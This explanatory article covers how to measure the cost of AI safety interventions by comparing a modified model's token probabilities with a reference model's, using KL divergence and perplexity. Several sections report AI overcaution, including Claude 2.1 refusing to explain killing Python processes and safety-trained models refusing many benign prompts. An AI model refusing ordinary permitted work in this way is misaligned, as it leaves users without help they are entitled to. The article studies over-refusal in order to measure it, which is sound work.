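# Measuring the cost of safety interventions by divergence from a reference model

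## What is being measured, and why people use a reference model

A safety intervention is any change that developers make to a language model, or to its outputs, to reduce harmful behaviour. The change can also alter the model's answers to harmless requests, and developers want to know by how much. A common method is to run the altered model and an unaltered copy on the same text and compare the probabilities they give to each possible next word. The unaltered copy is called the reference model, and the altered one, including any filter attached to it, is called the modified model. The comparison is usually summarised by either the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or the shift in perplexity.

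Anthropic faced the problem in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which it thought people could misuse to do serious damage in areas like cybersecurity. The company added classifiers that screen each prompt, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics. Anthropic said that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That percentage counts correct and mistaken interventions together, and it doesn't measure how much worse the replacement answers were. An average over all traffic also doesn't show which uses are most affected. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused or rerouted some test prompts. On one benchmark, ProgramBench,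 the fallback rate was 100%.

Another safeguard on the same model was harder to observe. It weakened answers to requests about building frontier language models without notifying users. The system card, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, listed steering vectors and light fine-tuning among the possible methods. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported, and after criticism the company decided to make it visible. A hidden safeguard like this may produce no refusals to count, so finding its effect on harmless requests about related topics, such as a student's question about distributed computing, requires comparing the answers with and without it.

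### Where the three interventions act

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. A small change early in an answer can therefore change the rest of it.

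Refusal training changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals, usually mix in ordinary requests with ordinary answers, and train the model further on this data. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the update can also change the probabilities of its responses to requests that nobody had in mind. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls a user who asked Claude 2.1 in 2023 how to kill all Python processes on an Ubuntu server. The model declined to advise on harming processes or systems, although "kill" is the command that stops a program. Lambert adds that deployment settings, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), also contribute to such failures.

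A steering vector changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it reads, without changing its weights. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers called its hidden state. One standard method averages the hidden states over texts that have some property and subtracts the average over texts that lack it. The difference is a direction that software can add to the hidden states while the model runs. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the operation as h + a‖h‖w, where h is the hidden state, w is a direction of length one and a sets the strength. A developer can change a at any time without retraining. Steering affects harmless and harmful requests alike unless another component controls when it is applied.

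An output filter is a separate classifier that reads the finished answer and lets it through, blocks it or replaces it. Many systems also screen the prompt, as Fable 5's classifiers did; Lambert gives WildGuard and Llama Guard as examples of such safety filters. Filtering doesn't change the underlying model's probabilities, so a benign request gets the model's usual answer if it passes and loses that answer entirely if it fails.

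### What counts as cost

Cost here means unwanted change in a model's behaviour on benign prompts, which a safe model should answer normally. If a model stops explaining how to make a nerve agent, that change is intended and should not count towards the cost.

Averaging divergence over all prompts can confuse an intervention's cost with its intended effect. Suppose that 1% of the test prompts are harmful, and that the model has changed 500 times as much on those as on the benign ones. The harmful prompts then supply about five sixths of the overall average, so it mostly measures the intended change. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which proposes a safety fine-tuning method for reasoning models, separates benign and harmful prompts into two disjoint sets. For the benign set, the training targets are the model's own answers from before fine-tuning, minus any that a safety filter rejects. The paper proves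 that no other targets acceptable to the filter are closer to the original model in KL divergence.

An older name for part of this cost is "alignment tax". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the term in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, after training GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Human raters much preferred InstructGPT, but its performance dropped on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. A model can also change in ways that no benchmark covers, and Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, point to shifts in style, coherence and persona. Fixed benchmarks measure only what their curators chose in advance, so they are poor at finding unexpected changes. Two models may even agree on the first token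 of an answer and then differ in how they hedge or justify it.

### KL divergence and perplexity

Take a vocabulary of three tokens. At some point in a text the reference model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the modified model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For each token, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, then average these logarithms. KL divergence is that average, and its value depends on which model's probabilities serve as the weights. With p for the reference and q for the modified model:

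- forward KL = KL(reference ‖ modified) = Σ p · ln(p/q)
- reverse KL = KL(modified ‖ reference) = Σ q · ln(q/p)

| Token | Reference (p) | Modified (q) | p · ln(p/q) | q · ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.108 | −0.092 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.081 | 0.122 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | about 0.027 | about 0.029 |

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Both sums are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and neither has an upper limit. People often say "KL distance", but KL divergence is not a true distance because the two directions can give different values.

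Forward and reverse KL barely differ in this example. They differ much more when one model does something that the other almost never does. Suppose the reference opens its answer to a benign prompt with a refusal once in 10,000 times, and the modified model does so half the time. If we count only "refuses" and "answers" as outcomes, forward KL is about 0.69 nats and reverse KL is about 3.9. Forward KL averages over the reference's responses, which are almost never refusals. Reverse KL averages over the modified model's responses, half of which are refusals that are very improbable under the reference.

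Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed piece of text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each token in the text, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Uses of perplexity differ in who wrote the text and which model scores it, but the usual check for side effects compares a model's perplexity before and after the intervention.

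That comparison can miss a change that KL divergence detects. For example, if an eleven-token text contains token A eight times and token B three times, and both models assign the probabilities from the table at every position, the reference model's perplexity is 2.010 and the modified model's is 2.013. The modified model gives A less probability and B more, and the effects on perplexity almost cancel over the whole text. Forward KL is still 0.027 nats at every position.

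### Capability metrics and distance metrics

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found the same cancellation in real models. They studied compression, which reduces the resources a model needs to run by, for example, storing its weights with fewer digits. Accuracy stayed within about 2% after compression, but up to 13.6% of individual answers switched between right and wrong, in roughly equal numbers each way. Developers had been declaring compressed models equivalent to the originals because benchmark accuracy hardly changed. Dutta and colleagues distinguished capability metrics, such as accuracy or perplexity, which measure how good a model is, from distance metrics, such as KL divergence, which measure how much it differs from the original. This distinction is useful well beyond compression.

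The case for distance metrics in compression rests on the goal of producing a drop-in replacement for the original model. But a refusal-trained model must differ from its reference on harmful prompts, so the argument applies only to benign ones. Even on benign prompts it applies imperfectly, because safety training might improve some answers, whereas compression isn't meant to. A modified model moves away from its reference when it corrects one of the reference's mistakes as well as when it introduces a new one. Distance from the reference therefore measures cost only to the extent that the reference was already behaving as it should.

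### Where the habit came from

Researchers first used KL divergence from a starting model to restrain training. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) adapted an idea from control theory, in which an agent maximizes a reward while staying close to a prior policy. Its prior policy was a sequence model already trained on data.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 with a penalty for diverging from the starting model. Human labellers chose the best of several continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The language model then trained to score well with the reward model. The researchers subtracted β · ln(π/ρ) from each reward, where π is the probability the model in training assigns to its own output, ρ is the starting model's probability for the same output, and β sets the strength of the penalty.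 Averaged over the model's outputs, this is β times the reverse KL. The penalty kept the outputs varied and within the range where the reward model's scores could be trusted. In the style tasks, it also helped keep the text coherent and on topic. When the researchers let the model drift further, it got higher rewards but its writing became less natural.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for much the same reasons. Ouyang and colleagues used a per-token version for InstructGPT, to stop the model from over-exploiting the reward model. The benchmark losses described above still appeared. The penalty discouraged InstructGPT from diverging from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 on customers' prompts, whereas the losses were relative to the original GPT-3 and on other tasks, so there was little reason to expect the penalty to prevent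 them. Mixing in further training on the pretraining data greatly reduced the losses.

Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still include the penalty, according to Lambert, but many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped it. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets it to zero on the grounds that the starting model rarely shows the behaviour the training is meant to produce, such as stopping its reasoning early. Penalising divergence from the starting model would make such new behaviour harder to learn.

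Divergence can be used to measure an intervention's side effects as well as to limit them. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) includes a KL test on harmless prompts in its procedure for choosing a safety direction inside a model. The test compares output probabilities before and after the direction is removed, and the direction is accepted only if the divergence stays below a threshold, for example 0.1. The paper interprets lower KL as meaning minimal unintended side effects. Sadeghi and Becker hold forward KL on neutral sentences at a fixed value, so that no steering direction looks better merely because it disturbs the model more. They interpret KL more cautiously, warning that equal KL need not imply equal disruption on particular tasks.

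People like KL divergence partly because it needs no labels, since the reference model supplies the standard of comparison. By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to judge answers, and even after screening and training, those contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. KL divergence also covers every token the model might have produced, including words that no test author thought to check. It takes little computation, because both models process the same text once and a few lines of code compare the results. But it requires access to the models' token probabilities, so an outside tester who receives only finished text cannot compute it directly.

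Forward KL doesn't account for what the tokens mean. Suppose A, B and C in the table are "quick", "fast" and "rapid". Moving 0.1 of the probability from A to B then makes no difference to the user. But if B is the "Sorry" that opens a refusal, the same shift makes the modified model refuse three benign requests in ten, up from two in ten for the reference. Forward KL is 0.027 nats in both cases, so it is an open question whether a small divergence means a small cost for real interventions and prompts.

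## Choosing the reference model and the prompts

The reference model and the modified model should differ only in the safety intervention, because the divergence covers everything that changed between them. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't learned to answer requests. Further training turns it into an assistant. Safety training may follow, and developers may then add a steering vector or an output filter. A saved copy from any of these stages can serve as the reference model, and so can the finished model with its steering vector or filter switched off.

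### The pretrained base model

The pretrained model is usually the wrong reference, because the comparison counts everything that made the model an assistant as a loss caused by making it safe. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, gave the pretrained Gemma-2-27b and its assistant version the same school maths problems, with instructions but no worked examples. The pretrained model solved 6.7% of them and the assistant solved 85.4%. Any divergence between these two models includes the change that produced this improvement.

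Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined which words assistant training changes. They gave an assistant model 1,000 prompts and had it answer each one by always choosing its most likely token. At every position, they showed the pretrained base model the same prompt and answer so far, and noted how the base model ranked the assistant's token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

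On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted, although the paper also gives a range of 5–7% shifted across its three pairs of models. Words that conveyed facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, were mostly unshifted. The words that shifted most were stylistic ones such as "Thank", "Hello", "Here" and "Remember". Words used in refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "However", also shifted often. The two models' probabilities grew more alike as the answer went on.

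Divergence from a base model counts "Thank you for reaching out" and "Sorry, I cannot" in the same total, which is a problem for measuring safety training. Fei and colleagues applied the ranking method to larger models and found that the base model and the assistant differed mostly where the base model was uncertain. When Llama-2-70b gave its top token a probability below 0.1 on maths problems, the chat version had a different top token more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference from a base model therefore arises because the base model has no settled way of replying.

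A developer can't isolate the safety training by subtracting one divergence from another, either. Suppose, to invent a case, that a pretrained base model opens its reply to a benign prompt with an answer 20% of the time. The assistant does so 90% of the time before safety training and 70% afterwards. If we count only "answers" and "doesn't answer" as outcomes, the divergences are:

| Reference | Compared with | Forward KL (nats) |
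|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base model | Assistant before safety training | 1.36 |
| Pretrained base model | Assistant after safety training | 0.53 |
| Assistant before safety training | Assistant after safety training | 0.12 |

Safety training made the assistant fail to answer three times as often, and only the last row measures that change directly. When divergence is measured from the base model, safety training seems to have reduced it by 0.83 nats.

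The ranking method works with any reference. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, used it to study training on maths and reasoning problems that they had generated from programming contests. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several of the model's own answers to each problem. Their "base model" was whatever model they started from, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which other researchers had already trained to reason. A reader who sees "KL from the base model" in a paper therefore has to check which model that is.

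| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model to assistant (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Maths and reasoning, supervised fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Maths and reasoning, GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning on one kind of problem shifted nearly as many token positions as turning a pretrained model into an assistant. The shifted words included "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm", and Zhang and colleagues infer that the model had partly learned the phrasing of the training data. After GRPO, the few shifted words were more often about calculation, such as "count" and "sum". The GRPO runs also included a small KL penalty, which probably helped keep the shift low. GRPO still improved scores more. It raised Qwen3-4B's maths average from 64.2 to 69.0, while supervised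 fine-tuning raised it to 65.0. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) followed a different reinforcement learning run on a maths model and also found that most tokens stayed stable and the change was concentrated in a small subset.

The ranking method uses only the trained model's most likely token, so it can miss changes that matter for safety work. If the probability of a refusal rises from 1% to 40%, the position still counts as unshifted as long as the usual opening remains most likely, whereas KL divergence reflects the rise.

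### The model just before the intervention

For refusal training, the natural reference is the last copy saved before safety training. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) freezes such a copy and also uses it during training. It penalises forward KL from the frozen copy on benign prompts and trains the model towards refusals on harmful ones. *ThinkSafe* also freezes a copy of the model before safety fine-tuning.

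The choice of reference model can change whether safety training appears to reduce accuracy. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on three safety datasets. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks was 57.8% before this training. It fell to 18.5% after training on short, direct refusals and to 40.7% after training on STAR-1, a dataset whose examples reason about a safety policy. They also report 40.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model. If that model were the reference, the STAR-1 version would appear to have lost no accuracy, even though it scored 17 points lower than s1.1-7B did before safety training.

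Sometimes no suitable copy exists, because developers mix safety examples with other training data in a single run. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train on safety and reasoning problems together. They define the "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before alignment, and count any improvement as zero tax, so gains from the reasoning problems could hide a loss from the safety examples. For individual training steps, though, Sun and colleagues use a stricter comparison, between the joint update and an update on the reasoning problems alone. Developers could do the same for a whole run by training a second copy without the safety examples and using it as the reference. This would better isolate the effect of the safety data but would require another training run.

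Choosing a reference is easier for a steering vector, since developers can switch it off and compare the same weights with and without it. That comparison isn't enough when the model has also been retrained. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) retrains a model so that steering vectors disturb it less, by penalising KL divergence between the steered model and the original. Switching the vector off after this training doesn't restore the original model, and the paper notes that maintaining performance without steering is difficult. The reference should then be the model before retraining, so that the comparison includes any side effects of the retraining.

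For an output filter, the reference is the same model with the filter off. For Claude Fable 5, that would be the model without its classifiers. Claude Opus 4.8, which answers some queries in Fable 5's place, counts as part of the modified model. Outside testers usually can't make this comparison because they can't switch off a company's filter.

If a product has several safety interventions, developers can remove them one at a time to find how much divergence each adds to the rest. A filter that blocks only requests the model would have refused anyway adds almost none, even if it would add a lot to a model without refusal training.

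### Harmful, benign and borderline prompts

Even with the right reference, the tester has to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, because most of the change on harmful prompts is intended.

Sun and colleagues averaged the KL divergence between the aligned model and the model before alignment at each token position, and plotted the results separately for safety prompts and general prompts. On safety prompts the divergence stayed high throughout the answer, which they took as evidence that the training had changed the model's reasoning as well as its opening words. On general prompts it was very low, which they took as evidence that the training had preserved the model's abilities. An average over both sets would have had no clear meaning, because a high value suggested effective training on the safety prompts but would have suggested lost abilities on the general ones.

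An invented example shows how badly such an average can mislead. Suppose 95% of a tester's prompts are benign and 5% are harmful, and the tester compares two versions of refusal training:

| | Benign prompts (95%) | Harmful prompts (5%) | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.01 nats | 4 nats | 0.21 nats |
| Version B | 0.05 nats | 3 nats | 0.20 nats |

More than 95% of version A's pooled average divergence comes from harmful prompts, so nearly all of it is intended. Version B moved the model five times as far as version A on benign prompts, and less far on harmful prompts, where its behavior was supposed to change. Version B still seems gentler because its pooled average is slightly lower.

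The pooled average also depends on the share of harmful prompts, which the tester chooses. If λ is that share, the pooled average is (1 − λ) times the benign average plus λ times the harmful average. Raising λ from 5% to 20% would increase version A's pooled average from 0.21 to 0.81 nats without any change to the model.

Borderline prompts are harder to handle because only some of the changes in the model's responses are wanted. Someone who asks which common medicines are dangerous together may be a worried parent or may intend harm. A developer might want the model to add a warning and leave out the doses, but not to refuse. KL divergence would include all of these changes without separating the wanted ones from the unwanted ones.

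Which requests a model should refuse also depends on the product. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that a civics tutor may have to refuse requests for targeted political manipulation while still answering factual questions about the same election. They trained Qwen3-8B only on harmful political prompts. Unsafe responses on three broader safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals on XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, rose from 2% to 74%.

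Their remedy also suggests how to measure divergence near the boundary between harmful and benign requests. From each harmful prompt they generated a harmful paraphrase and a benign request on the same topic. Adding these pairs to the training data cut refusals on held-out benign requests from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals on the matching harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. A tester can compute divergence separately on the harmful and benign halves of such pairs, and so attribute much of the change near the boundary to one side or the other. Some prompts aren't clearly harmful or benign, and they need a separate figure and a human reader.

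*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) varies the comparison by class of prompt. It deals with steering vectors that can disturb refusals as a side effect. Its training objective penalises any fall in the probability of refusal on harmful prompts, and any rise on benign prompts, relative to the unsteered model. On prompts meant to bring out the steered behaviour, the objective preserves the output probabilities, using text written by the originally steered model. The unsteered model would be a poor reference for these prompts because it lacks the behaviour that the vector is meant to produce.

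### Matching the prompts to real use

A low average divergence on benign prompts is weak evidence about uses that the prompts leave out. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a side effect can be observed only where the affected behaviour has a chance to appear. For instance, a steering vector that makes a model worse at admitting uncertainty might show no effect on requests for recipes. The researchers tracked 67 behaviours and tested every steering direction on six fixed sets of prompts, including a borderline set of dual-use requests and benign prompts.

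The best source of benign prompts is a sample of what users ask, where privacy rules allow it. Rare but important uses, such as questions in specialist fields, still need their own prompt sets. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions on five of the eight benchmarks. If medical questions make up 1% of a sample, a tenfold increase in their divergence would raise the overall average by only 9%.

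The difficulty of the prompts also affects how much two models diverge. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) compared two models on reasoning problems at five levels of difficulty. The models had the same most likely token at 93.11% of positions on the easiest problems and 90.79% on the hardest. The share of positions where they differed therefore rose by about a third, though neither model had changed. A developer who tests one intervention on harder prompts than another may mistake the effect of the prompts for a higher cost.

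Results in one language may not carry over to another. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the Olmo model refused 6.5% of benign prompts in Amharic and 47.9% in Czech, while the Llama model refused 25.0% in Amharic and 11.3% in Czech. After multilingual safety training, Llama refused none of the benign prompts in either language. This improvement would have increased the KL divergence from the earlier model.

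Off-target and incoherent answers are worth checking for as well as refusals. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that models often refused close to half of its benign prompts, and that they gave off-target or incoherent answers more often in African languages than in English. A low refusal rate in a language may therefore mean only that the model misunderstood the requests.

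### Human text or the model's own answers

The tester must choose the text on which to compare the two models. One option is fixed human text. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for its main measurements of compressed models. Another option is to have the reference model answer the prompts and score both models on those answers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) did this for most tests, but used the real continuations of WikiText passages for pretrained base models, which tend to fall into loops when they always choose the most likely token. Human text also has the advantage that every model processes identical tokens.

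For compression, the choice of text may not matter much to the ranking of models. Nikolić and colleagues also measured KL on responses alone, and its correlation with benchmark scores across 28 versions of a Qwen model was −0.73, compared with −0.72 on WikiText. There is less reason to expect such similar results for safety interventions. Compression can disturb a model's predictions on any text, but encyclopedia articles contain no requests to refuse, so a model that had begun to refuse many benign requests could still predict Wikipedia almost as well as before.

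The reference's answers to benign prompts are therefore the better default text to score. They represent what users would have received without the intervention, and the tester can save them once and score every candidate on the same text. If the reference refuses a benign prompt, a modified model that answers properly will appear to have got worse, so such prompts belong in a separate group. Averaging the divergence over an answer can also hide a refusal, because refusal training tends to change the first few tokens most, so testers should keep the value at each position. Values from different texts aren't directly comparable, even for one model. Felicio found that the same KL could correspond to quite different numbers of changed tokens.

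### A procedure for choosing

1. Choose a reference that differs from the modified model only in the intervention, and name the exact version.
2. Write down which requests the product should answer, and sort the prompts into benign, borderline and harmful before running either model.
3. Sample benign prompts from real use, and add separate sets for the languages and specialist fields that matter.
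4. Have the reference answer the prompts, save the answers, and set aside any benign prompts that it refused.
5. Report each set separately, with its number of prompts. If readers need a single figure for cost, average over benign prompts only and state the weights.

| Intervention | Reference model | Prompt sets to report |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The copy just before safety training, or a copy trained on the same data without the safety examples | Ordinary benign prompts; each half of the borderline pairs; harmful prompts, as a check on the intended effect |
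| Steering vector | The same weights with the vector off, or the original model if developers retrained it to tolerate steering | The same sets, plus prompts on which the steered behaviour could appear |
| Output filter | The same model with the filter off and all other safeguards unchanged | Benign prompts from real traffic; benign prompts from the fields the filter screens; borderline and harmful prompts |

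## Computing KL divergence and perplexity

At a single position in a text, KL divergence is a short sum over the vocabulary, like the three-token table in the first section. For a whole answer, the sum covers every answer the model could give. There are too many possible 200-token answers to list, so testers estimate the divergence from a sample.

### From one token to a whole answer

Because token probabilities multiply, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Averaging over answers gives the chain rule:

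KL of the whole answer = Σ over positions of (average KL at that position, over prefixes)

A prefix is the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that KL divergence weights each prefix by the probability that the first-named model would write it. Forward KL, KL(reference ‖ modified), therefore averages over prefixes that the reference writes, and reverse KL averages over prefixes that the modified model writes.

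The difference can be large. Suppose the reference model opens its answer to a benign prompt with a refusal 1% of the time, and the modified model does so 30% of the time. The rest of the answer adds 0.01 nats to the KL divergence in either direction after an ordinary opening, and 2 nats after a refusal, because the two models word their refusals differently.

| | Opening | Rest, after an ordinary opening | Rest, after a refusal | Whole answer |
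|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.309 | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.010 | 0.01 × 2 = 0.020 | 0.339 |
| Reverse KL | 0.778 | 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007 | 0.30 × 2 = 0.600 | 1.385 |

The wording of refusals supplies 6% of the forward KL and 43% of the reverse KL.

Whole-answer KL also grows with length. A steady 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 5 nats over 500, so a figure means little unless marked "per token" or "per answer". Averaging over all tokens in a test set gives long answers more weight, so a 20-token refusal counts one-twentieth as much as a 400-token answer.

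### What each direction punishes

Forward KL is large when the modified model rarely produces something that the reference often produces, and reverse KL is large when the modified model often produces something that the reference rarely does. In the first section's example, refusals rose from one in 10,000 answers to one in two, which gave a forward KL of 0.69 nats and a reverse KL of 3.9. If instead the reference included a worked example in half of its answers and the modified model did so in one in 10,000, forward KL would be 3.9 nats and reverse KL would be 0.69.

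Forward KL is therefore better at finding content that an intervention removed, and reverse KL is better at finding content that it added, such as refusals and stock warnings. Forward KL also rises when a model refuses more often, because refusals take probability away from ordinary answers, but it rises slowly. If the reference almost always answers, forward KL is roughly the logarithm of how many times rarer answers have become, so even a model that refuses 99% of benign prompts scores only about 4.6 nats.

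Reverse KL takes more compute than forward KL when comparing many versions of a model, because each version has to generate new answers. Testers worried about over-refusal (refusals of benign prompts) should usually compute both.

### Fixed text and fresh samples

In teacher forcing, both models read the same fixed text and the tester compares their probabilities at each position. If the text is human-written, like the Wikipedia passages that Nikolić and colleagues used, the KL at each position is exact, but the average is neither the forward nor the reverse KL of the models' own answers because the prefixes come from human writers. If the reference model wrote the text by sampling from its probabilities, the average estimates forward KL. If the reference model always chose its most likely token, the result is repeatable but doesn't estimate forward KL, because the text follows only one of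 the model's possible answers.

Teacher forcing also makes the modified model continue from the existing text at every position, even where the model would have written something else. If the model would have opened with "Sorry" where the text has "Sure", the test records a divergence at that position, supplies "Sure" and moves on. Evaluators have to let the model generate its own text to see what it would have written after "Sorry".

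*Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) estimates KL divergence from sampled answers. One model writes answers of up to 512 tokens, and the software records the log-probability of each token. The other model then processes the prompt and the finished answer in a single pass to compute its own log-probabilities for the same tokens. Subtracting the second model's total from the first's gives one log-ratio per answer, and the average of these ratios estimates the KL divergence. The experiments set temperature and top-p to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. Lower values would sharpen or cut off the distribution, and the log-probabilities would have to be adjusted to match. Because of the length limit, the estimate covers only the first 512 tokens of each answer.

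### Three estimators and a better one

The log-ratio is correct on average but noisy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared it with two alternatives. To estimate reverse KL, sample from the modified model and let r = p/q, the reference's probability for the sample divided by the modified model's. Then:

- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = ½(ln r)²
- k3 = (r − 1) − ln r

Here are their values for the three-token example from the first section, where the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the modified model assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

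| Sampled token | Chance | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.167 | −0.154 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

The true KL divergence is 0.029. k1 is correct on average, but it can be negative on a single sample, whereas KL divergence is never negative. k2 is never negative, but here it averages 9% too high. k3 is correct on average because r averages 1 over the modified model's samples, so the added term r − 1 averages zero. It is also never negative, because ln r never exceeds r − 1.

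Schulman tested all three on pairs of bell curves. The table gives bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL.

| | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the true KL is 0.005, reducing the standard error to 10% of that value takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. k3 looks clearly better on these results, and many reinforcement learning libraries use it.

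k3 can perform worse on language models. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and measured its KL divergence from the original model. They used 512 prompts and drew 4,000 samples for each. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole reviews, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the low average to numerical instability. The large spread came from negative reviews, where r was very large because the fine-tuned model seldom wrote them but the original model gave them fairly high probability.

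Heavy over-refusal produces the same pattern. Suppose the reference refuses a benign prompt once in 10,000 times and the modified model answers it once in 10,000 times. The reverse KL is 9.21 nats, counting only whether the model refuses. A tester who draws 100 samples will almost certainly see 100 refusals, and k3 will then average 8.21 nats. The missing nat comes from the rare answer, for which k3 is almost 10,000 nats. Software usually applies k3 to each token and adds up the results, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes. This keeps the ratios smaller, but the same problem can still occur at a single opening token.

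Amini and colleagues' own estimator uses Rao–Blackwellization. It samples answers, computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of estimating it from the sampled token, and adds up the positions. In the film-review test it gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11, so it needs about half as many samples as k1 for the same precision. The estimate is never negative, and its variance is never higher than k1's. The method adds little computation, because a model already computes the probabilities of all tokens before sampling one. For forward KL, it is the same as teacher forcing on answers that the reference sampled.

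All these estimators depend on where the text came from. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 on text from any source other than the one it assumes is still a nonnegative divergence but estimates neither direction of KL. Shah and colleagues found that when k1 and k3 are used as training penalties, both can push training in the wrong direction, depending on where they enter the objective, even though their values are correct on average. This doesn't affect their use for measurement.

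### Keeping only the top tokens

Computing KL exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which for some Qwen models is about 150,000 tokens. Saving all these probabilities for 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would take about 300 gigabytes at four bytes each. Testers often save probabilities for only the most likely tokens instead. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports that the 16 most likely tokens held most of the probability.

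The treatment of the remaining probability matters a great deal for refusals. A reference model might give its two most likely opening tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, and spread the last 0.1 over thousands of others, with almost nothing on "Sorry". If refusal training halves the first two to 0.35 and 0.1 and moves the freed 0.45 to "Sorry", the exact forward KL is about 0.62 nats.

| Treatment of the other tokens | Forward KL (nats) |
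|---|---|
| Drop them and rescale the top two to add up to 1 | 0 |
| Lump them into one "other" token | 0.45 |
| Keep "Sorry" separate and lump the rest | 0.62 |

Rescaling hides the refusals completely, because the two top tokens keep the same proportions. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) points out that KL after rescaling is a different quantity, not a way to compute the full KL with less work. Lumping the remaining tokens together preserves the total probability, but it can lower the KL and never raises it. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), which uses this method, notes that how the tail is handled matters little when the retained tokens hold most of the probability. In the example, the retained tokens hold only 45% of the modified model's probability. Saving the top tokens of both models, instead of only the reference's, would have kept "Sorry"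 in the list.

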